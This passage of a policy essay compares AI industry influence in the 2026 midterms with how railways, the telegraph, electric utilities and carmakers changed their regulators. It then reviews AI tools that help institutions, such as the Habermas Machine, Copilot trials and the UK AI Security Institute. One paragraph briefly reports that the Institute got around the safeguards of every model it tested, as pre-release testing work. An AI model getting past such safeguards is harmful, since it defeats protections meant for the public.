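| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The group's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Such donations may still buy access to the winners. In South Carolina, a Republican stronghold, the group's network spent more than $4 million on the Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost.

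A Democratic primary in New York in June attracted the most attention. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost. Public First spent more, $15 million, to support him, so it is hard to say that industry spending decided the race, although Bores blamed AI "oligarchs".

Both networks had largely withdrawn by the autumn. They put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The public had turned against the industry, partly over data centres and electricity bills. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won the House of Representatives, and several of their candidates had campaigned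 against AI companies and the politicians close to them, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). The new members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both worked on major state AI laws and had help from Public First.

These results count against the idea that AI money already controls American legislatures. Politicians still needed votes, and voters used that leverage. But election results cannot show how many legislators stayed silent about AI because they had watched an opponent's group spend $8 million on one primary. Candidates who wanted stricter rules also relied partly on money from Anthropic, an AI company that may not always want the same rules as the voters who elected them.

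## Whether railways, electricity and cars also changed their regulators

American railway companies bought political influence more than a century before AI companies tried to. This history is evidence against the claim that earlier technologies did not change their regulators, and much of the contrast between AI and electricity or cars depends on that claim. The strength of the evidence depends on how railways, the telegraph, electricity and cars affected institutions, who repaired the damage and how long the repair took.

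### Railways

Railway companies needed land and credit from Congress. In 1864 the promoters of the Union Pacific, which was to build the eastern part of the first line to the Pacific, gave bonds to people with influence in Congress, and Congress doubled the company's land subsidy. Its grant was as large as New Hampshire and New Jersey combined, according to *Capital Tracks*, a New Republic review of a book by the Stanford historian Richard White.

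White argues that the companies invented the modern lobby to get such favours. He found receipts for bribes in the archives, according to *Railroad hyperbole echoes all the way down to the dot-com frenzy* (2012), which reports on one of his talks. In WESA's *How Trains Railroaded the American Economy* (2011), he describes how the lobbyist Grenville Dodge realised that lobbyists could achieve little alone, and manufactured "grass roots" support. But White found no all-powerful conspiracy, and railway founders could damage a legislature without any plan to control it. He compares the founders of one railway to "four fat men in an octopus suit, all fighting each other", and thinks they knew nothing about railways.

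Free passes were a cheaper form of influence. Railways gave them to legislators, judges, tax assessors and reporters, and could refuse to renew them. Parsons (1906), in *The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, quotes a company's reply to an Illinois legislator who had asked for a new pass, which reminded him that he had voted against a bill that mattered to the company and asked why it should favour him again. Parsons also describes a conductor confiscating a judge's pass in front of the other passengers after the judge had twice ruled against the railway. Parsons was a reformer and many of his informants are anonymous, but Congress thought free passes were common enough to ban them that year.

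Courts could in theory make railways pay for the harm they did. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that courts failed to do so because large companies could afford to subvert them through delay, intimidation, bribery and influence over the choice of judges. In the battle for the Erie railway, each side had judges who issued orders on request. Families of workers who died in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

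Glaeser and Shleifer's model explains why courts that could control small companies would fail with large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costs a small railway $1,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident by two percentage points, from 3% to 1%. The company will take the precaution only if an accident would cost it more than $50,000 in damages, because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000. A fine of only $2,000 has the same effect if an inspector has an even chance of noticing that the precaution is missing. If corrupting the judge or the inspector after being caught would cost $60,000, more than either the damages or the fine, the company would rather obey.

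If the railway grows to twenty times its size, the precaution costs $20,000, so damages have to exceed $1 million, while the fine has to exceed only $40,000. Corruption still costs $60,000, so the company will corrupt the judge but obey the inspector. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that regulation was an efficient response to courts that could no longer cope. But at forty times the original size, the fine would have to exceed $80,000, and the company would save money by corrupting the inspector too.

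The evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. Glaeser and Shleifer count skilled lawyers and political pressure, as well as bribes, as subversion, so we cannot infer from low compensation how many judges were corrupt. They also rely heavily on muckraking journalists, who wrote to provoke reform.

Illinois adopted a new constitution in 1870 and became the first state with a permanent agency for economic regulation, according to *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*. Farmers' organisations known as the Grange then won control of several legislatures in the West and South, which passed laws to control the railways. The Supreme Court upheld state regulation in 1877. But the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes the state commissions as ineffective and even corrupt, and in 1886 the Court ruled that states could not regulate commerce across their borders. Congress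 passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, after more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*.

The new Interstate Commerce Commission could not set rates, and federal courts rejected its attempts to do so, as the Cato Institute (2015) recounts. Courts that the railways had influenced were now obstructing efforts to regulate them. The law that created the commission was almost forgotten until Congress strengthened the commission in 1903 and 1906, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Interstate Commerce Act*. The Hepburn Act came in 1906, 42 years after the Union Pacific's promoters handed out their bonds. It outlawed free passes, and the commission's staff grew from 178 in 1905 to 527 in 1909, according to Citizendium's *Hepburn Act*.

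Some writers doubt that this was a repair. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that railway companies wanted federal regulation because it stopped them from undercutting one another. Marginal Revolution's *Regulatory Capture and Judicial Incentives* (2010) quotes the economist John Kay, who concludes that the commission ended up managing a railway cartel. This objection fits the 1903 law against secret discounts, which the railways supported. It fits the 1906 law less well, because that law gave the commission power over rates and most railways fought it.

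### The telegraph

Western Union bought its two main rivals in 1866 and controlled most of the American telegraph network from then on. *News over the Wires* (1994), by the historian Menahem Blondheim, describes the company's close partnership with the Associated Press (AP), a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news by wire. Western Union gave the AP favourable rates, and AP members promised not to support rival telegraph companies. A newspaper outside the AP could hardly compete, because it had to pay more for less news.

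The arrangement weakened the press's role in the adaptation loop, which is to notice harm. Newspapers were well placed to report that a monopoly was overcharging the public, but many benefited from the monopoly. Congress considered dozens of bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1900 and never created one. The press was only part of the reason, since Western Union also lobbied Congress and many politicians disliked public ownership on principle.

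In 1900 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press (AP) had to serve all newspapers on equal terms. The AP avoided the ruling by dissolving and re-forming in New York, where the law suited it better. Congress extended the railway commission's authority to communications in 1910, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Competitors may have done more than the court or Congress to limit the AP's power. The publisher E. W. Scripps founded the rival United Press in 1907, and the telephone gave people another way to send news. But AP members could still keep local competitors out of the AP until 1945, when the US Supreme Court found that their rules violated competition law.

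### Electricity

Electric companies concentrated on changing public opinion. In the 1920s many Americans wanted cities to own their power plants, as they owned their waterworks. The National Electric Light Association, whose members produced over 90% of the country's electricity, campaigned for private ownership. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the campaign one of the largest propaganda efforts in American history, according to DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the ‘Largest’ Propaganda Campaigns* (2023).

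The historian David Nye, in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*, describes how the association supported news agencies that sent free articles and editorials to local papers, whose editors often did not know who had paid for them. Some papers printed as much as half of what they received. Publicity staff also wrote letters to the editor and had prominent local people sign them. Papers in New England printed the equivalent of 156 pages of this material in 1923. Utilities spent over $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927.

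Nye's figures measure what newspapers printed, not whether readers changed their minds. In Louisiana and Mississippi, 52 papers carried just over 4,500 column inches in a year, or less than two inches a week for each paper. Disguising the material may have mattered more than its volume, because readers who would have discounted an advertisement had no reason to discount a neighbour's letter.

Electricity companies also outgrew their regulators. Many states had commissions that controlled electricity prices. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main utility, had promoted such commissions and told other owners that the commissions would protect their monopolies, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (1986). In the 1920s, holding companies bought utilities in many states and overcharged them for services, using structures that state regulators could not properly oversee. By 1932, three of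 these holding companies controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society.

In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the utilities. Several senators had wanted to hold the hearings themselves because they doubted the agency was up to it, but it produced 96 volumes of reports over seven years, according to the FTC's own history. It first examined the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, and then its finances, as Time's *Utilities* reported during the inquiry. The *New York Times* helped to expose the utilities' ties to local newspapers, running five front-page headlines on the subject in May 1931.

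The stock market crash of 1929 also helped reformers. Fifty-three utility holding companies failed in the following years, which gave many investors a reason to want new rules. In 1935 Congress debated a bill to break up the largest holding companies. One congressman received more than 800 telegrams against it from a single town in Pennsylvania, and became suspicious because so many of the names came from the beginning of the alphabet. A Senate inquiry found that a utility's agents had sent telegrams in the names of people who knew nothing about them. Ninety years later, officials in California uncovered doubtful AI-era comments by checking on the supposed authors in a similar way.

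The Public Utility Holding Company Act became law in August 1935, about fifteen years after the publicity campaign began. Congress repealed it in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

### Cars

In the early 1920s most people in American cities thought of streets as public space for everyone, including children at play. When a car killed a pedestrian, newspapers and judges usually blamed the driver. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how the car industry changed these attitudes. Its campaign intensified in 1923, after more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would limit every car in the city to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

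The industry then tried to change how people explained accidents. Its main trade association wrote free articles for newspapers using crash details that reporters sent in, and these articles often blamed the pedestrian. Motoring clubs popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", slang for an ignorant country person. They also helped write the Los Angeles traffic rules of 1925, which restricted where pedestrians could cross. Many other cities copied these rules.

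The car industry also funded experts. Miller McClintock, a leading traffic researcher, wrote in 1925 that wider streets would only attract more cars. The carmaker Studebaker began to fund his research bureau, and within a few years he was arguing for more road space. In terms of the adaptation loop, the industry influenced how society agreed on the cause of a harm. It is less clear how much of the change in opinion the industry caused. The number of cars in the United States nearly tripled in the 1920s, and millions of new drivers had their own reasons to see streets differently.

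Ralph Nader, a young lawyer with no ties to the industry, did much to start reform with *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which blamed carmakers for dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate committee. Congress passed a federal safety law that September, 43 years after the Cincinnati vote. The law made cars safer but did not restore pedestrians' freedom to use the streets, and California relaxed its jaywalking rules only in 2023.

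Cars also gave the police more power. The legal historian Sarah Seo explains in *Policing the Open Road* (2019) that respectable citizens rarely dealt with the police before cars. But almost every driver breaks some traffic rule, so cities hired more officers and gave them wide discretion over whom to stop. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained illegal goods. Seo argues that judges mostly adjusted the law to suit the police instead of limiting their discretion. Cars therefore increased the capacity to enforce rules while weakening a check on how officers used it. The Court banned random stops in 1979, but in 1996 it let officers use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to investigate something else.

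### How long repair took, and who did it

| Damage | Approximate start | Main repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway influence over legislatures and courts | 1864 | Hepburn Act, 1906 | 42 |
| Western Union's partnership with the AP | 1866 | Supreme Court ruling, 1945 | 79 |
| Utilities' disguised publicity and escape from state control | 1920 | Holding Company Act, 1935 | 15 |
| Car industry's influence over who took the blame for accidents | 1923 | Federal safety law, 1966 | 43 |
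| Wide police discretion over drivers | 1925 | None comparable | Over 100 |

The dates are debatable. For example, ending the telegraph case in 1907, when the AP gained a serious rival, would roughly halve its length. But on any reasonable dates, technologies were changing the institutions that regulated them long before AI, and electricity and cars did so too, contrary to what some people say. This removes one reason to discount the historical record, but that record is only moderately encouraging. Most repairs took decades and people suffered in the meantime, with cars killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1966.

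Outsiders did much of the work in each repair: organised farmers, a rival news agency, a federal commission and an unknown lawyer. None was a complete outsider. Farmers depended on trains, and many members of the Congress that passed the Hepburn Act had travelled on free railway passes. But the companies they corrected did not choose them and could not easily deprive them of income or information. This independence seems to have mattered more than having no contact with the technology.

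Institutions also closed the gap in bursts, whereas in the gap model they close the same share of it every year. Congress did little about holding companies until investors had lost their savings, and little about car design until General Motors' treatment of Nader became a scandal. A long period without progress therefore does not prove that a shortfall will last, but no one can rely on a scandal or a crash arriving in time.

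All these cases come from one country, where elections continued and courts stayed open. They show that repair is possible under those conditions, but not how often it fails elsewhere.

### What might still be different about AI

Older technologies had several of the features that one could use to argue that AI is different despite this history. The argument is that AI does the judging and writing itself, reaches many institutions at once, moves faster, and comes from a few suppliers.

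| Feature | Printing press | Telegraph | Office computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judging or writing | No | No | Partly: applies rules that people wrote |
| Reaches many institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spreads faster than institutions adjust | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Comes from a few suppliers | No | Yes | Partly |

Railways could bribe judges, but the judges still had to write the opinions. Computers, however, took over part of the work of judging long before language models, as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal showed. They also changed what courts accepted as fact. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, using evidence from an accounting system called Horizon that often showed money missing when none was. Courts in England presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and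 the defendants had no way to inspect Horizon. A judge found in 2019 that the system had been unreliable, and Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

Horizon could produce a wrong figure, but unlike a language model, it could not draft the prosecutor's argument, the judge's reasons or the newspaper's report of the trial. Other people rely on those texts to check whether a decision was sound, so the ability to draft them is the feature of AI with the weakest precedent.

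Changing many institutions at once is much less new. Printing changed churches, universities, courts and governments, as the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein showed in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), and the railways reached legislatures, courts and the press at the same time. Adaptation depends on whether enough institutions escape damage to repair the others. Suppose five institutions could each correct a certain mistake, and AI has an even chance of disabling any one of them. All five fail about 3% of the time if they fail independently, but 50% of the time if they all depend on the same model and fail together. AI could therefore be more dangerous than railways without reaching more institutions, because the railways' bribes and free passes did not give every judge and editor the same blind spot.

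Rapid spread does not by itself set AI apart from earlier technologies, since the number of cars in the United States grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to about 8 million in 1920. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's January 2026 update, "Time Horizon 1.1", found a doubling time of about three months since 2024. But both estimates measure AI's capabilities, while institutions respond to how people use it.

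A better measure is the share of federal court plaintiffs without a lawyer, which roughly doubled within three years of ChatGPT's release, probably in large part because of AI. The fastest repair in the table took fifteen years. If institutions repair themselves at the old pace, AI will do more damage than railways did before institutions catch up. The speed of AI's effects would not matter if repair sped up as much, as it did with invented citations, which started to decline in less than three years.

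Western Union is a close precedent for concentrated supply because it controlled the wires that newspapers depended on. By contrast, more than 200 European towns had presses by 1500, so an author whose book one ruler banned could often find a printer elsewhere. IBM dominated the market for large office computers in the 1960s, but its customers decided what their programs should do. Nagar and Eaves note that the United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. That figure doesn't measure concentration among companies, and anyone can run the models that several Chinese developers give away. Western Union could delay a newspaper's story or overcharge for sending it, but it lacked an AI developer's power to influence how the story is written.

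Of the precedents, office computers come closest to combining the four features, and historians of railways and cars say the least about them. The Horizon case is a bad sign because correction took two decades even though the software only added up accounts.

### Farrell and Shalizi's reading

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see continuity in this history. They argue that AI, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy, lets huge numbers of people coordinate by simplifying information. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, a census category similarly simplifies a household, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

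Farrell and Shalizi take their example from the historian William Cronon's account of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good and poor grain until the result just qualified for a more profitable grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to have the same difficulty, which would delay both noticing the harms and agreeing on their cause.

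They also point out that models do worse in rare situations because developers train them to do well on average. An official can use a strange case to understand a policy better, while software may apply the usual pattern with too much confidence. New harms first appear as strange cases, so an agency that sorts its complaints with AI might get better at handling familiar problems and worse at noticing new ones.

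Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless doubt that AI will transform government as its enthusiasts hope or its critics fear. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either group imagines, because they expect officials to manipulate AI as they manipulate everything else. Chinese provinces, for example, have long falsified economic statistics to please their superiors. If those superiors turn to AI-written reports, Farrell and Shalizi expect local officials to try to influence the documents on which the reports draw.

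AI could resemble older social technologies and still be dangerous. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvest, so the central government took too much grain and more than 30 million people starved. This was an ordinary bureaucracy, but no independent court, newspaper or opposition party could correct it. The comparison with older social technologies supports the view that outside checks matter, whether or not AI is unusual.

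### Nagar and Eaves's reading

Nagar and Eaves, researchers at University College London, see AI as a shock that widens differences between institutions. They borrow the idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose standard example is the Black Death, which turned a small difference between eastern and western Europe into a large one. The plague killed 30% to 50% of Europe's population, which made workers scarce and raised their wages. Lords in eastern Europe had the power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger there, while western lords did not hold wages down and feudalism weakened.

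Nagar and Eaves expect AI to do the same because it affects many sectors in different ways, moves faster than law and is unevenly available, and because governments disagree about what it is. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise and has appointed an AI minister, while Britain, which worries more about large-scale harm, has built an institute to test models. They predict that institutions will diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays in a few countries, and least if it improves slowly and spreads widely. In the gap model, even countries that start in the same position and suffer the same yearly damage would diverge if one repaired its institutions faster.

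Nagar and Eaves's evidence does not fully support their argument. One country's choice of a minister differs from another's choice of a testing institute, but neither shows that an institution has become better or worse. Their most useful example is a 2024 study of American social media companies. The companies removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because the law was stricter about copyright. This shows that old laws determine how institutions respond to AI, but not that the differences between countries are growing. The countries with the most AI may also suffer the most reflexive effects, which would reduce the advantage Nagar and Eaves expect them to have.

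The history of railway regulation gives some support to both readings. As Farrell and Shalizi would expect, farmers, merchants and rival companies fought over the rules, and none of them got exactly what they wanted. As Nagar and Eaves would expect, states regulated the same technology through very different institutions. The Massachusetts railway commission had few formal powers but won respect by publishing its findings, while commissions in other states were corrupt. These differences narrowed once Congress imposed federal rules on interstate lines.

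No legislature has authority over the world's governments to do that for AI, so divergence is more likely to last between countries than it was between American states. But governments can still learn from one another, and Nagar and Eaves advise those without their own experts to join agreements like the one under which the American and British AI institutes share information. A foreign institute with its own staff and tests could also correct errors in a country whose courts, agencies and newspapers had all come to depend on the same model.

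## How AI can strengthen the institutions that must adapt

Regulators can use AI to do some of their own work, whereas a railway commission in the 1880s could not use a locomotive to check a railway's accounts. AI can read, compare and draft, and courts and agencies are short of people to do these things. Much of the adaptation loop consists of such work, including going through complaints, summarising objections to a rule, checking accounts and finding old decisions that were wrong. If AI did part of this well, an institution would close more of the gap each year, and the reflexive effect would be helpful.

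### Examples from each step

Hospitals offer a measured example of how AI can help institutions notice harms sooner. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AI helps clinicians in the National Health Service analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total. The number of suspected lung cancers they identify within 24 hours has risen by 11.5%, or about 400 patients a month, and the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. The figures include no comparison with hospitals that lacked the software, and a suspected cancer may turn out to be harmless. Lung cancer is also a familiar harm, so developers can train software on thousands of labelled examples, which rarely exist for the harms of a new technology.

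The British government has built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations. A language model proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each response to the themes it mentions. In its first live use, in 2025, Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials also read every response and agreed with its sorting most of the time. The government reported that the disagreements had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked.

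Later that year Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have reread them all. This process is good enough for finding common views, but it could overlook an engineer's warning about a faulty valve, because a point that only one person makes may not get its own theme.

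In China, AI increased the state's capacity to enforce its rules, but the people in charge of enforcement did not want it to. Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes Zero Trust, a system that compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, though not all of them were necessarily guilty. In 2019 local governments began to abandon the system under pressure from the officials it monitored.

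AI has helped a California county correct its property records. Many old American property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948, but they stayed in the records, and in 2021 California told its counties to find and remove them. Santa Clara County alone had more than 24 million deed documents. Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford trained an open language model to find the clauses, which county staff then reviewed. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, they estimate that the model saved 86,500 hours of reading, or about fifty years of work for one person.

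This task was unusually well suited to AI because the clauses are easy to recognise, a person can check each one in seconds, and hardly anyone wanted to keep them. The assistant that reduced errors in Los Angeles debt cases also had a clear list of legal requirements to check. Robodebt would have been harder to correct with such a tool, because the government already knew about the problem and was defending the policy.

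### The Habermas Machine

A society also has to agree before it can act. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published experiments in *Science* on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. The procedure had several stages:

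1. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model wrote several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and a simulated election among these predicted rankings picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticism to write a new set.

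Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. After the discussions, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their numbers alone would have. This matters because a mediator could easily produce agreement by ignoring them.

The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the experiments do not show that AI beats a skilled mediator. Tessler and colleagues also note that the system does not check facts. A group could therefore agree on a false account of what caused a harm. Whoever runs the AI mediator could also train it to favour one side, which is a serious risk because AI is good at persuading people.

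The experiments are now two years old, and no government seems to have used the Habermas Machine for a binding decision, but related tools have reached local politics. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them online. AI software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. The summary showed local leaders where residents already agreed, though the leaders still had to choose which ideas to pay for.

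### AI assistants in the British civil service

Most officials use AI for more ordinary work. In the largest British trial, which ran from September to December 2024 without a comparison group, 20,000 officials in 12 departments and agencies used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* (2025).

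The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the department had given out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through managers or colleagues, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the adjustment missed. The evaluation also had no measurements from before the trial and relied on people's own estimates of their time. The trial excluded job centre staff, who deal with the public.

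The best evidence on output comes from a smaller pilot, reported in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department issued 1,000 licences and analysed diaries from 300 users. It subtracted from the time savings any time people spent on output they never used, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. Half an hour spent making an image that nobody needed, for example, counted as half an hour lost. The adjustment cut the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours per task to 0.5, and on presentations from 0.8 hours to zero.

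The department then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
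| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few for firm conclusions, and their skills may have differed. Still, the data analysis result casts doubt on self-reports. In the diaries, users thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour per task, but the people under observation took longer with it and made more mistakes. METR found a similar discrepancy in a 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since both studies, so the results are a poor guide to what assistants can do now, but they are still a good reason to measure the work itself.

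The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. Some users spent the time on more valuable work and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Even when officials use the time for work, the institution may not get faster. If a permit needs three signatures and waits nine days for the second, saving the first official 26 minutes makes almost no difference to the applicant.

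Official claims about time saved can also be hard to interpret. HM Treasury says that the tax authority's AI assistant supported 6.3 million interactions in 2025–26 and freed "around 400 full-time equivalent work hours". Taken literally, 400 hours is about a quarter of a second per interaction. If the figure means a year's work by 400 full-time staff, the saving is about six minutes per interaction, which is plausible where the assistant replaced a phone call.

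### The UK AI Security Institute

Governments can also add capacity by building new institutions. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department but recruits heavily from AI companies and universities. Its research director, Chris Summerfield, helped develop the Habermas Machine. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and £66 million a year. The equivalent American agency receives only $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period.

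The institute's main job is to test AI models, often before their release. Government experts can then examine a model before criminals or the public have it, which reverses the usual order. By December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models. It had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But safeguards were improving. Testers needed about 40 times as long to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier.

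In 2026 the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the newest models had exceeded this trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That July the institute warned that tests with a small computing budget may understate what a model can do, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. An institute with little money may therefore run tests that make a dangerous model look safe.

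This is good evidence that a government can build the capacity to notice AI's dangers quickly. But like the early federal railway commission, the institute has little formal power. It cannot block a release, and companies give it access by agreement. For its first two years, it also shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, so reporters, courts and opposition politicians could make little use of them.

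### Better decisions or better justifications

In a 2026 essay for the magazine Pax Machina, Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that bureaucracy would survive advanced AI and could improve with it. He defines bureaucracy as a society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale. AI could help with all of these and make agencies "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could inspect how they reached a decision. For example, a resident who objected to a new road could have an AI system read the whole planning file and find where officials dismissed a study of air pollution.

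The economist James Broughel doubts that this would lead to better decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he accepts that AI could make agencies more capable, but argues that Caputo leaves out officials' incentives. With AI, an agency that decides first and justifies afterwards would only produce better justifications, so inspecting its files would reveal very little. Broughel predicts that government will become busier but no more effective unless reforms make agencies answer for results.

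Broughel also thinks AI will weaken the incentive to give agencies good information. Suppose a company can spend $20,000 on a detailed comment about a rule that would cost it $300,000. If the comment has a one in ten chance of changing the rule, it is worth $30,000 to the company. If poor AI-written comments flood the agency and officials start to skim everything, the chance may fall to one in twenty. The comment is then worth only $15,000, so the company does not write it and the agency loses the company's expertise. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and the owners of good cars stop selling.

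Broughel believes that the procedures the public sees are largely formalities, but he also cites a survey that suggests otherwise. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 American government offices, and almost all said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules, though they had an obvious reason to say so. Robodebt, which officials continued despite what they knew, supports Broughel more clearly.

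In a note published with the reply, Caputo concedes that agencies might only pretend to be open and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could itself change agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine them directly. Officials have more reason to avoid weak arguments if they expect somebody to find them. This is plausible where the overseers want to find faults, but AI scrutiny would achieve little in a legislature whose majority supports the agency's policy. The overseers' AI may also miss a fault if the agency used the same model to write the justification.

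Overseers could avoid part of this problem by checking predictions instead of explanations. If a regulator says that a rule will prevent 200 injuries a year, a legislature can compare that figure with hospital records five years later. Good prose would not help an agency whose prediction was wrong. AI could reduce the work enough to make such checks practical for thousands of rules. However, it would be hard to know how many injuries there would have been without the rule, and officials might start to predict only what is easy to achieve.

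In their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, so it can either spread power or concentrate it. One of their favourite examples is CalMatters, a Californian news organisation that records what state legislators say, how they vote and who gives them money. It uses AI to alert reporters to anything unusual, such as a change of position that follows a large donation. Sanders and Schneier also want governments to fund public AI models, as Switzerland has done, so that public bodies do not have to depend on a few companies.

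Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, strongly criticise the Department of Government Efficiency, which avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, but maintain that people can separate the technology from those who control it. Hartzog and Silbey disagree because they think AI's design itself encourages people to defer to it. The Chinese case fits Schneier and Sanders's view better, since officials who disliked what the software found got rid of it.

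An institution can also grow stronger in the service of one person, which makes their view less reassuring. Henry Farrell makes this point in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. AI looks like the ideal way to get an obedient bureaucracy if you believe that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme and that human-level AI is coming soon. Such an agency might make and enforce decisions faster but lose the officials who would have objected to a bad rule.

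### When outsiders adopt AI first

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe two ways advanced AI could upset the balance between a state and its society. The state could gain so much from AI that it becomes despotic, or so little that it loses its legitimacy as people and companies with better tools go around it. For most public bodies today, the second danger is nearer. Agencies and courts adopt new tools later than the people who deal with them, because they have to run a tender, check security and privacy, and make sure people can still appeal their decisions.

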